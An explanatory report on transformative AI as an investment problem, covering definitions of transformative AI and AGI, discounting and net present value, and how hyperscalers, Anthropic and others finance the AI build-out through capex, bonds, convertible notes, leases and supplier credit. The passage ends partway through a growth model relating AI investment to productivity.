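# Investment incentives and the economics of transformative AI

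## What is transformative AI, and what does it mean to invest in it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No existing system has done that, but some companies tell investors that such a change is coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its share prospectus that it believes AI will transform every sector in ways "greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet" (quoted in Saini and Wang, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). Because a prospectus is meant to sell shares, this statement is evidence of little beyond what Anthropic tells investors.

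Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. The industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the chips, buildings and electricity this work needs, much of it well before any transformation could pay it back. Economists therefore study transformative AI partly as an investment problem.

### Definitions by scale, by tasks and by profit

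The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was explaining why a grant-maker might make AI a priority. He compared causes by the largest effect each could have, so he defined transformative AI by comparison with major changes in history. He deliberately did not require a humanlike mind, so a system could be transformative without consciousness or many human abilities if it were good enough at something important enough.

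Karnofsky admitted that "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a lot to judgment, and he added a more detailed test. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size;
- systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages;
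- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about cost matters for investors. A system that could do a lawyer's work at ten times a lawyer's salary would be a scientific achievement but would not meet that condition. Karnofsky also noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. Machines able to do half of all paid work would not change the economy much if law or mistrust kept them mostly unused. A narrow tool that greatly sped up one branch of science could change the economy without affecting most jobs.

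Other writers soon used the word more loosely. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Karnofsky's essay, published a short note stressing that it meant a larger change than the usual talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution" implied. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collected four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One covered any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which arguably includes many existing chatbots. Another covered radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power", so a surveillance system could qualify by shifting power without increasing output. The paper proposed distinguishing levels of change. Nuclear weapons irreversibly changed one domain, electricity spread through nearly all domains, and the industrial revolution altered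 the path of growth. Karnofsky's definition belongs at the highest level, with the industrial revolution.

Economists want a definition they can measure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasters often translate Karnofsky's idea into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Raising annual growth from 3% to 30%, for example, would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, set no growth rate and define the term by a large and sustained effect on living standards, "particularly through impacts on consumption or existential risk". On their definition, an AI that caused a catastrophe would also be transformative.

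Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an older term for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested the phrase around 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a book title. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, to describe systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

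There is no agreed test for AGI. Sarma and colleagues list several in current use in a RAND review, which language models largely drafted and the human authors checked. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and co-authors instead compare a model with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning and memory, and score GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme also grades how independently a system acts.

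Forecasts differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap may be real, since automating all labour requires firms to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. The wording surely explains another part, because Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

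AGI can also be defined financially, as it reportedly was in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that set the threshold by profits. A profit test can give a different result from tests based on tasks or growth. If ten firms sold equally good AI that did most office work, at a price barely above its running cost, the AI would pass a test based on tasks and might in time pass one based on growth, but its makers would earn next to nothing. A single firm whose AI product took business from its rivals could pass a profit test without the economy growing any faster.

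### Buildable, valuable, profitable

Someone who buys shares in a frontier developer because they expect AI to change everything is relying on three claims: that engineers can build such a system, that it would be valuable to society, and that it would be profitable for the people who funded it. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

An AI system may exist for a long time before it is much use to anyone. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when people use it widely and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. AI's gains might come sooner, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But the number of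 users is weak evidence of higher output, and factories also used electric motors long before productivity rose across the sector.

A technology can also benefit a country while losing money for the people who financed it. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s produced a national rail network, but many of the shareholders who funded it suffered heavy losses. This one case doesn't show how often that happens. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, compares Anthropic's share sale to such manias.

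AI could also be profitable without bringing broad prosperity. Andrews and Farboodi point out that enthusiasm for AI may reflect a belief in profit opportunities that never lead to widespread or lasting prosperity. Investments can even be profitable while causing net harm if the costs fall on outsiders, which economists call an externality. Anthropic's legal form reflects the possibility that private and public interests diverge. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty does not determine how much profit the company would give up in a given case.

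Large estimates of market size tend to blur value and profit. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* describes how the company in effect presented a $40 trillion opportunity by estimating the economic value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. A seller of AI could charge less than that, depending on how much of the work the AI can do and how many rivals offer the same thing, and its profit would be smaller still.

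### What each firm sells to the next

Whether transformative AI is profitable to its funders also depends on which firm they funded. There are usually several companies between a chip factory and a person using an AI product, each selling something to the next.

Chip makers come first. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell processors, and much of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic names its dependence on the Taiwanese company TSMC as a significant vulnerability. NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* reports that Broadcom and Google develop AI processors jointly.

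Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet that own very large data centres, buy the chips and sell the use of computing power. They have competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes agreements under which Anthropic rents Nvidia-powered computing from SpaceXAI. The contracts can run for years, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the newsletter writer thezvi, relays a report that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud computing regardless of how much it uses.

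Frontier developers use that computing power to build models, then sell access to them by subscription or charge by usage. Some buyers use the models directly. Others are application sellers, who build a product on a developer's model, such as a coding assistant or a tool for searching contracts, and sell it to businesses or consumers. Application sellers pay the developer for their customers' use of the model.

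Companies often operate at more than one stage of this chain. Google designs processors, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications. It has also invested in Anthropic, as Saini and Wang note, and so has Amazon. Both supply Anthropic with computing power, and NDTV Profit reports that the risks Anthropic discloses include competition from the cloud providers' own models. A developer's success can therefore benefit such a company as a supplier and shareholder but hurt it as a rival.

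A company's place in the chain determines how much risk it carries if demand falls short. A chip maker that has delivered its chips and been paid is safe on that sale but not on future ones. A hyperscaler has a contract, but its value depends on the customer's ability to pay. The developer is the most exposed. Anthropic's revenue, for example, depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, so that mismatch is large.

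### What a future payoff is worth today

Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, because an investor could have put today's money to work in the meantime. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require before they will supply money. If it is *r*, a receipt of *F* after *n* years is worth

F / (1 + r)^n

today. The net present value of an investment is the sum of all its future receipts, each discounted in this way, minus what it costs. A positive figure means that it returns more than its funders require.

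An investment of 100 that returns 300 after ten years is worth making at a cost of capital of 8% but not at 15%, even if the technology is the same. At 8%, the 300 is worth about 139 today, so the net present value is 39. At 15%, it is worth about 74, so the net present value is minus 26. The investment breaks even at a cost of capital of about 11.6%.

Delay has a similar effect. At an 8% discount rate, the 300 is worth 64 today if it arrives after twenty years, and about 14 if it arrives after forty. If the lag is as long as it was for factory electrification, an investor could be right about the technology and the eventual sum and still have made a poor investment.

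The return an investor requires depends on the kind of claim they hold. Equity is a share of a company's ownership that entitles the holder to whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Debt is a loan that the company must repay with interest, ahead of its shareholders, whether or not it does well. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms, so the holder has a lender's protection at first and can share in the gains if the company succeeds.

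Anthropic has used all three. According to the Observer, it offered shares at $70 to $78 each in November 2026. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi puts the return on its junior debt, which ranks behind other loans, at around 8.5%. Shareholders rank behind all lenders and would normally want a higher return, so a rate well above 8% is reasonable to try for a frontier developer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and that these are now converting into shares.

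Investing in an untried technology can make sense even though most such investments fail. Suppose the outlay is again 100, with a 90% chance of getting nothing back and a 10% chance of getting 3,000 after ten years. The expected receipt, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is 300, and at 8% that is worth the same 139 as before. The investment is good on average, although the investor will probably lose everything. This calculation already includes the chance of failure, so the investor should not also raise the discount rate to account for it. An investor who spreads money over many such projects has a decent chance that one of them pays for the rest, but that chance is lower if they are all AI companies that would fail for the same reason.

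This reasoning applies much better to owners than to lenders. Someone who lent the same 100 at 8% would be owed 216 after ten years and, with a 10% chance of collecting, could expect about 22. Lenders therefore look for borrowers with signed contracts or buildings that can be resold, while companies with a small chance of success mostly need equity or convertible notes.

The investment in this example breaks even if the chance of success is 7.2%. At 5%, the expected receipt is worth about 69 today, and the investment is clearly not worth making. Nobody can measure to within a few percentage points the chance that a particular company will build transformative AI and grow rich from it, so two careful people can use the same method and reach opposite conclusions about whether to invest.

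In the standard theory of asset prices, which Andrews and Farboodi set out, the discount factor varies with the state of the world, because an extra dollar matters more to people when they are poor than when they are rich. With transformative AI, unlike with railways, it could be zero in some outcomes, either after human extinction, when no investor is left to spend the money, or in an economy so abundant that everyone can already consume without limit. Gains that arrive only in those worlds would add nothing to an investment's value today. If 3 of the 10 percentage points in the example belong to such worlds, the remaining 7% chance of 3,000 is worth about 97 today, slightly less than the outlay.

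## Who is paying for the AI build-out, and how?

Capital expenditure, or capex, is company spending on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly chips, buildings and power supply. Five American companies do most of this spending: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Oracle, a database company that now also rents out AI data centres. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up their capex from company filings and forecasts. The dollar figures below are in billions.

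| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

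Private fixed investment is what American businesses and households spend on buildings, including housing, and on equipment and software. Under the forecast for 2026, five companies would account for about a seventh of it.

Third-quarter results suggest that the forecast was slightly low. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and their combined guidance for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $32.0 billion and free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) of minus $23.7 billion for the financial year to May 2026, so its capex was about $56 billion. Adding this to the other four companies' guidance puts the five on course for roughly $776 billion to $796 billion. If the Wachters' projections for the wider economy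 hold, this is about 2.5% of GDP and 14% of private fixed investment.

These shares are approximate. They compare the companies' worldwide capex with American GDP, and that capex includes things like Amazon's warehouses that have little to do with AI. The table also leaves out the developer xAI and four smaller data-centre companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. Definitions of capex differ too. Amazon's third-quarter capex is $78.7 billion in Fitzgerald's count, which includes finance leases (long rentals that work much like buying on credit), but $75.8 billion in the Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The 2027 column is the Wachters' own estimate, since no company had issued formal guidance for that year.

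Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts American railroad investment at an average of 2.4% of GDP a year between 1865 and 1890, and investment in telecoms and fibre at 0.8% between 1996 and 2003. AI spending has now reached the railroad level, but only for one year so far, while the railroads sustained that average for 25 years.

### Cash flow, shares and convertible notes

Until recently the largest companies could pay for their data centres with cash from their other businesses. The operating cash of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta exceeded their capex by $144.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, but by only $1.3 billion in the same months of 2026, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the 2025 period and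 nothing in the 2026 period. Their shareholders are therefore already paying for part of the build-out with money that the companies used to return to them.

Microsoft still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, while Finance.ua's figures show Amazon at minus $33.5 billion, Alphabet at minus $9.1 billion and Meta at minus $2.1 billion. These four companies and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

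Reported profit is a poor guide to available cash. Alphabet announced a record quarterly profit of $112 billion in July 2026, but 69% of it came from unrealised gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Alphabet can't spend those gains unless it sells the stakes. In the same quarter, more cash left the company than came in, for the first time in its history.

Companies whose cash flow falls short can sell new shares. Oracle raised $20 billion between June and August 2026 by gradually selling ordinary shares at the market price (Oracle, 2026). Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, according to Finance.ua. Meta's plan to raise up to $97.5 billion involves a new class of non-voting shares (CNA, 2026). Meta's shares fell by more than 11% after the announcement, but some of that fall may be a response to its first quarterly cash outflow in more than a decade, which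 it reported at about the same time.

Companies without a large older business depend more on new shareholders. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns xAI, listed in June 2026 at $135 a share. It raised $75 billion, which rose to $85.7 billion when its banks used their option to sell extra shares. That is slightly less than the $88.1 billion that Finance.ua reports SpaceX plans to invest in 2026 alone.

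Anthropic followed in November. The Tech Portal reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83, above its initial price range, and raised $81.3 billion. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, bringing the total to $107.3 billion. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, counting only the shares already issued. It was the largest initial public offering on record before any extra shares, although SpaceX's final total was higher than $81.3 billion. According to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for members of the public. These investors share in the risk but have little control, because the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes.

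OpenAI, which has so far stayed private, closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon. But $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* (2026), so OpenAI received less than the full $122 billion at the time. By the end of October, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut the target for its next round from $30 billion to about $20 billion (AI Central, 2026).

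Convertible notes have been especially important for Anthropic. Under a March 2026 agreement, it can issue up to $42 billion of them to the chip designer Broadcom to help cover equipment lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) gives the terms. The notes normally pay 9% interest, slightly more than the roughly 8.5% on Anthropic's junior debt. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so $85 of debt would buy $100 of shares. Conversion would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company when it was already doing worse than planned.

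### Bonds, private credit and separate companies

The hyperscalers have also borrowed heavily in the bond market. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that they issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with terms of more than five years. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion to $125.1 billion over those nine months.

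Weaker borrowers pay much more to borrow. CNA reports that bond yields have soared for CoreWeave, a smaller, heavily indebted company that rents out AI computing power, so its next loan will probably cost more. Until recently OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes them as in effect renting the creditworthiness of the hyperscalers. A bank that wouldn't lend to a frontier developer might finance a data centre leased by Microsoft.

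Van Nieuwerburgh cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley projection that hyperscalers' computing needs will require about $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside capital. The projection includes about $800 billion of private credit, which is lending by investment funds directly to borrowers, outside the banks and the public bond market. It also includes $200 billion of corporate bonds and $150 billion of structured finance, in which a lender packages many claims together and sells them on. Hyperscalers have since issued more than the $200 billion in bonds projected for the whole period.

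Much of this lending goes to special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that exist to own an asset and carry the debt that pays for it. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a Meta data-centre project of about two gigawatts that cost around $30 billion. Meta owned all of it at first, then sold 80% to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The resulting joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, about 90% of the project's value.

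Beignet's lenders want twenty years of rent, while Meta wants to be able to leave if its needs change. The contract is a compromise. Meta will rent the site under five four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, and may leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves, the owners will put the buildings up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. Under American accounting rules, neither the rent for later leases nor the guarantee appears as a debt on Meta's balance sheet, even though Meta must either keep renting or be bound by the guarantee.

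Beignet's debt pays 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the loan, and Meta pays it through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that investors value Meta like a software company, and that Meta gains more from keeping that valuation than it loses in extra interest. He may be right, but the contract would look the same if Meta mainly wanted to be able to leave. Similar contracts are common. Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

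### Borrowing against chips

A lender can also take the chips as security. Van Nieuwerburgh compares this with aircraft leasing, where the lender can repossess a plane and rent it to another airline, but AI chips lose their value faster. Alphabet writes off its servers over six years, although faster processors arrive every two or three. Six years may be reasonable, because an old chip can still do useful work after a faster one appears. But a lender who needs to sell the chips depends on their resale price, and according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*, nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

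In Anthropic's largest deal of this kind, in October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Because Anthropic's credit is weak and the value of the collateral is uncertain, Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding. For example, if Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the lenders up to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

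According to UA.News, Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion. The chips are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Broadcom helps make. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers use them. Broadcom's guarantee therefore matters most to the lenders if the chips turn out to have little value.

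### When suppliers fund their customers

In the $63 billion deal Broadcom is the seller of the equipment and also takes on some of the buyer's risk. If it lends to Anthropic as well, the deal becomes an example of circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer who spends the money on the supplier's products. With the amounts above, the money could move like this:

1. The banks and Blackstone arrange up to $63 billion for the new company.
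2. The new company pays that money to Broadcom for chips and networking equipment, which Broadcom can record as sales.
3. Anthropic takes delivery of the equipment and owes the new company regular lease payments.
4. Anthropic issues convertible notes to Broadcom, up to the $42 billion limit, and uses the cash to make some of those payments.
5. The new company passes the payments on to its lenders.

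If Anthropic used the notes to fund as much of the lease as it could, Broadcom would have lent it two-thirds of the price of the equipment. The real share will probably be lower, because Anthropic has other Broadcom-related leases and only some payments qualify for the notes. Adding the $42 billion of notes to the $43 billion guarantee would also be wrong, because each lease payment Broadcom funds reduces the debt it has guaranteed.

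Manufacturers such as truck and aircraft makers have long lent to their customers, who repay the loans from what the vehicles earn. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large customers.

Supplier credit inflates demand when the buyer's own customers never pay enough to cover the purchase. Suppose a chip maker sells a developer 100 worth of chips and lends it 40 of the price. If the developer's customers eventually pay enough to cover the 100 and a return on the 40, the chip maker has just been paid later. If they only pay 60, the chip maker has reported 100 of sales on 60 of demand and will have to write off the rest. The two cases look identical in the year of the sale. The loan is more likely to be ordinary credit if it is a small part of the price, carries a market rate of interest,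 and goes to a buyer who has other ways to pay.

Anthropic's deals give mixed results on these tests. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing capacity that should cost more than $20 billion, so AMD's investment could cover at most a quarter of the price. The 9% interest on Broadcom's notes is close to what other lenders charge Anthropic. Outside customers paid Anthropic $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives, or about 1.5 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Most of what Anthropic buys today seems to reflect real demand, while the larger orders for later years depend on future growth.

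The six companies that bought $26 billion of shares from Anthropic in a private sale are also its suppliers. They make or design chips that Anthropic uses, or rent computing power to it. They may consider the shares a good investment, but they would also have reason to pay more than an outside investor would, since the money helps Anthropic buy their products. This is one reason to give the private sale less weight than the public offering in judging what Anthropic is worth. Finance.ua reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are supporting Meta's share plan too.

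Some of Oracle's customers help finance its build-out. They have prepaid for chips, or supplied chips they bought themselves, worth $75 billion in total. An advance payment is better evidence of demand than a sale on credit, provided the customer didn't get the money from another supplier. These arrangements also mean that Oracle's capex understates how much hardware is going into its data centres.

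### What frontier developers have promised to buy

Frontier developers rent most of their computing power, so their promises to pay for it appear in contracts and not in the capex table. Anthropic's are the best documented, although the totals in the press vary a lot. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), a Reuters report from September, describes a confidential draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners:

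| Partner | Amount ($ billions) | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | Largely not |
| Google | 111.1 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | 110 | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| AMD | more than 20 | Terms not reported |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts total about $414 billion, which matches Anthropic's statement that roughly 80% of the total is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that Microsoft, which built much of its AI strategy around OpenAI, now also earns money from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

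The amended prospectus of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, about $377 billion more than the earlier $518 billion. New contracts seem to explain most of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) summarises a later draft, seen by the Wall Street Journal, that included $86 billion for Nvidia chips rented from smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. Adding this to the earlier total gives $604 billion, which matches the Journal's figure of "over $600 billion". UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that the agreements with SpaceX, including xAI, had grown by $36 billion to as much as $120.5 billion by October. It also lists $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031.

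These additions total $247 billion to $272 billion, leaving $105 billion to $130 billion unexplained. Anthropic also has $125.2 billion of payments due under five-year leases for its own data-centre programme. These would close the gap almost exactly, but some of them may be the Broadcom leases already counted in the $518 billion, so the match could be a coincidence. The amended total also covers a longer period, running to 2045, while the first covered about a decade.

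Other totals appeared in the week between the two public filings because the 26 October version left the overall figure blank. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen. Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion counted $417 billion of agreements plus the reserved capacity. Neither total is directly comparable with the $895.4 billion, and the 80% share that Anthropic must pay regardless of use applies only to the September total.

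OpenAI's figures are less firm. CNA puts OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure plan at $500 billion, with the cost shared among OpenAI, the investors SoftBank and MGX, and Oracle. OpenAI has also told investors that it expects to spend $121 billion on computing by 2028, but this projection does not commit it to spending that amount.

Adding these commitments to the hyperscalers' capex would count much of the same equipment twice. The Wachters' estimate for Amazon in 2027, for instance, relies partly on capacity that Amazon has agreed to provide to OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon pays to build that capacity and expects to recover the cost from the developers' payments. Hyperscalers have also made commitments to suppliers based on such contracts. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and it would still owe its suppliers if a large customer stopped paying.

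Anthropic has enough money to cover the payments due in the next twelve months, which make up $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion it has agreed to pay. It had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments before its listing, which raised another $107.3 billion. Together, these cover a little over a quarter of the total, so the rest will have to come from customers or from further borrowing and share sales.

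## What returns would justify the spending?

Lenders and shareholders will keep financing the build-out only while they expect customers to eventually cover its cost. How much customers must pay depends on the price of the equipment, how long it lasts and the return its owners require.

### The revenue that one year of capex requires

Suppose companies spend $750 billion in one year, close to the 2026 forecast for the five largest spenders. Of this, $450 billion goes to chips that last five years and $300 billion to buildings and power supply that last fifteen. This split is a round assumption, but it is similar to Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown of the cost of an AI campus, in which computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds.

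If an asset yields the same amount every year for *n* years, and the cost of capital is *r*, its net present value is zero when that yearly amount is

cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Banks use the same formula to set mortgage payments. At a 10% cost of capital, the chips must yield $450 billion × 0.264, or about $119 billion a year, and the buildings $300 billion × 0.131, or about $39 billion. The owners need this $158 billion after paying for electricity, staff, repairs and other running costs. If running costs take half of revenue, customers must pay about $316 billion a year.

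The table shows how the required annual revenue, in billions of dollars, changes with chip life and the cost of capital when the other assumptions stay the same.

| Chip life | 8% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 419 | 441 | 497 | 617 |
| 4 years | 342 | 363 | 418 | 537 |
| 5 years | 296 | 316 | 371 | 490 |
| 6 years | 265 | 286 | 340 | 460 |

Wachter and Wachter use a required return of 15% for AI equipment, from a published range of 10% to 25%. Raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds $55 billion to the required revenue if chips last five years. Shortening the chips' life from five years to three adds $125 billion. The share of revenue spent on running costs matters at least as much. With five-year chips and a 10% cost of capital, the required revenue is $226 billion if running costs are 30% of it and $527 billion if they are 70%.

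The lifespans companies assume in their accounts don't establish how long chips last. Amazon lengthened the assumed life of its servers from three years to six between 2020 and 2024, then cut it to five for some of them in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta also lengthened theirs. According to Wachter and Wachter, these changes reduced the four companies' combined yearly depreciation, the charge that spreads an asset's cost over its life, by more than $10 billion. Assuming a longer life raises reported profit without changing how long the chips earn money. Wachter and Wachter assume a life of four years, and they cite estimates of two to three years for AI chips in constant use.

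The formula also assumes that a chip earns as much in its last year as in its first. If its yield falls by 20% a year as better chips arrive, the chips in the example must yield $169 billion in the first year instead of $119 billion. Customers would need to pay about $418 billion that year, although they could pay less later. Companies that expect old chips to lose value quickly therefore need customers soon after the equipment is ready.

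### How much AI earns so far

Microsoft's AI business had an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion in early 2026, up 123% in a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Together these are about a third of $316 billion. The sum leaves out OpenAI, Google and many others, and it may count some money twice, because frontier developers use revenue from their own customers to pay Microsoft for computing power. Meta sells little AI directly and would get much of its return through advertising, where it is hard to separate from other revenue.

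Equipment bought in 2026 will also generate most of its revenue in later years, so 2026 revenue is better compared with earlier spending. A rough estimate of earlier AI investment counts everything the five companies spent above their 2022 level of $155 billion. Under the assumptions behind the $316 billion figure, the extra capex of 2024 and 2025 requires about $125 billion of revenue a year. Current AI revenue looks broadly in line with that.

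The later spending is much harder to cover. The 2026 forecast adds $253 billion to the required revenue, and Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 adds $394 billion. By 2028, customers would have to pay about $770 billion a year, six times what the 2024 and 2025 equipment requires. Two more years of growth at Microsoft's 123% rate would multiply revenue by five. The spending could therefore pay off if AI sales keep growing at close to their recent rate, but there is little room for a slowdown.

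In September 2025 Oracle told investors that it expected revenue from its cloud infrastructure business to rise from $18 billion in the financial year to May 2026 to $144 billion four years later. Much of this would come from large AI contracts that customers have already signed, though a frontier developer can honour such a contract only if its own customers pay.

Customers will keep paying only if AI earns or saves them more than it costs. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom is visible in investment data "but not yet in productivity data". They report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American economic growth in late 2025. This growth came from building data centres, so it is weak evidence that using them has made anyone more productive.

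### Inferring a forecast from the spending

Sarma and colleagues regard capital investment as a useful signal about the future of AI, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Wachter and Wachter quantify this signal by estimating how much more productive AI must have become to justify the spending of 2024 to 2027.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output *Y* depends on its capital *K* and its productivity *z*:

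Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Here α, the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, is one third. Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, so a firm should keep investing until the last dollar only just pays for itself. Economists call this the first-order condition:

α × (z / K)^(1−α) = r + δ

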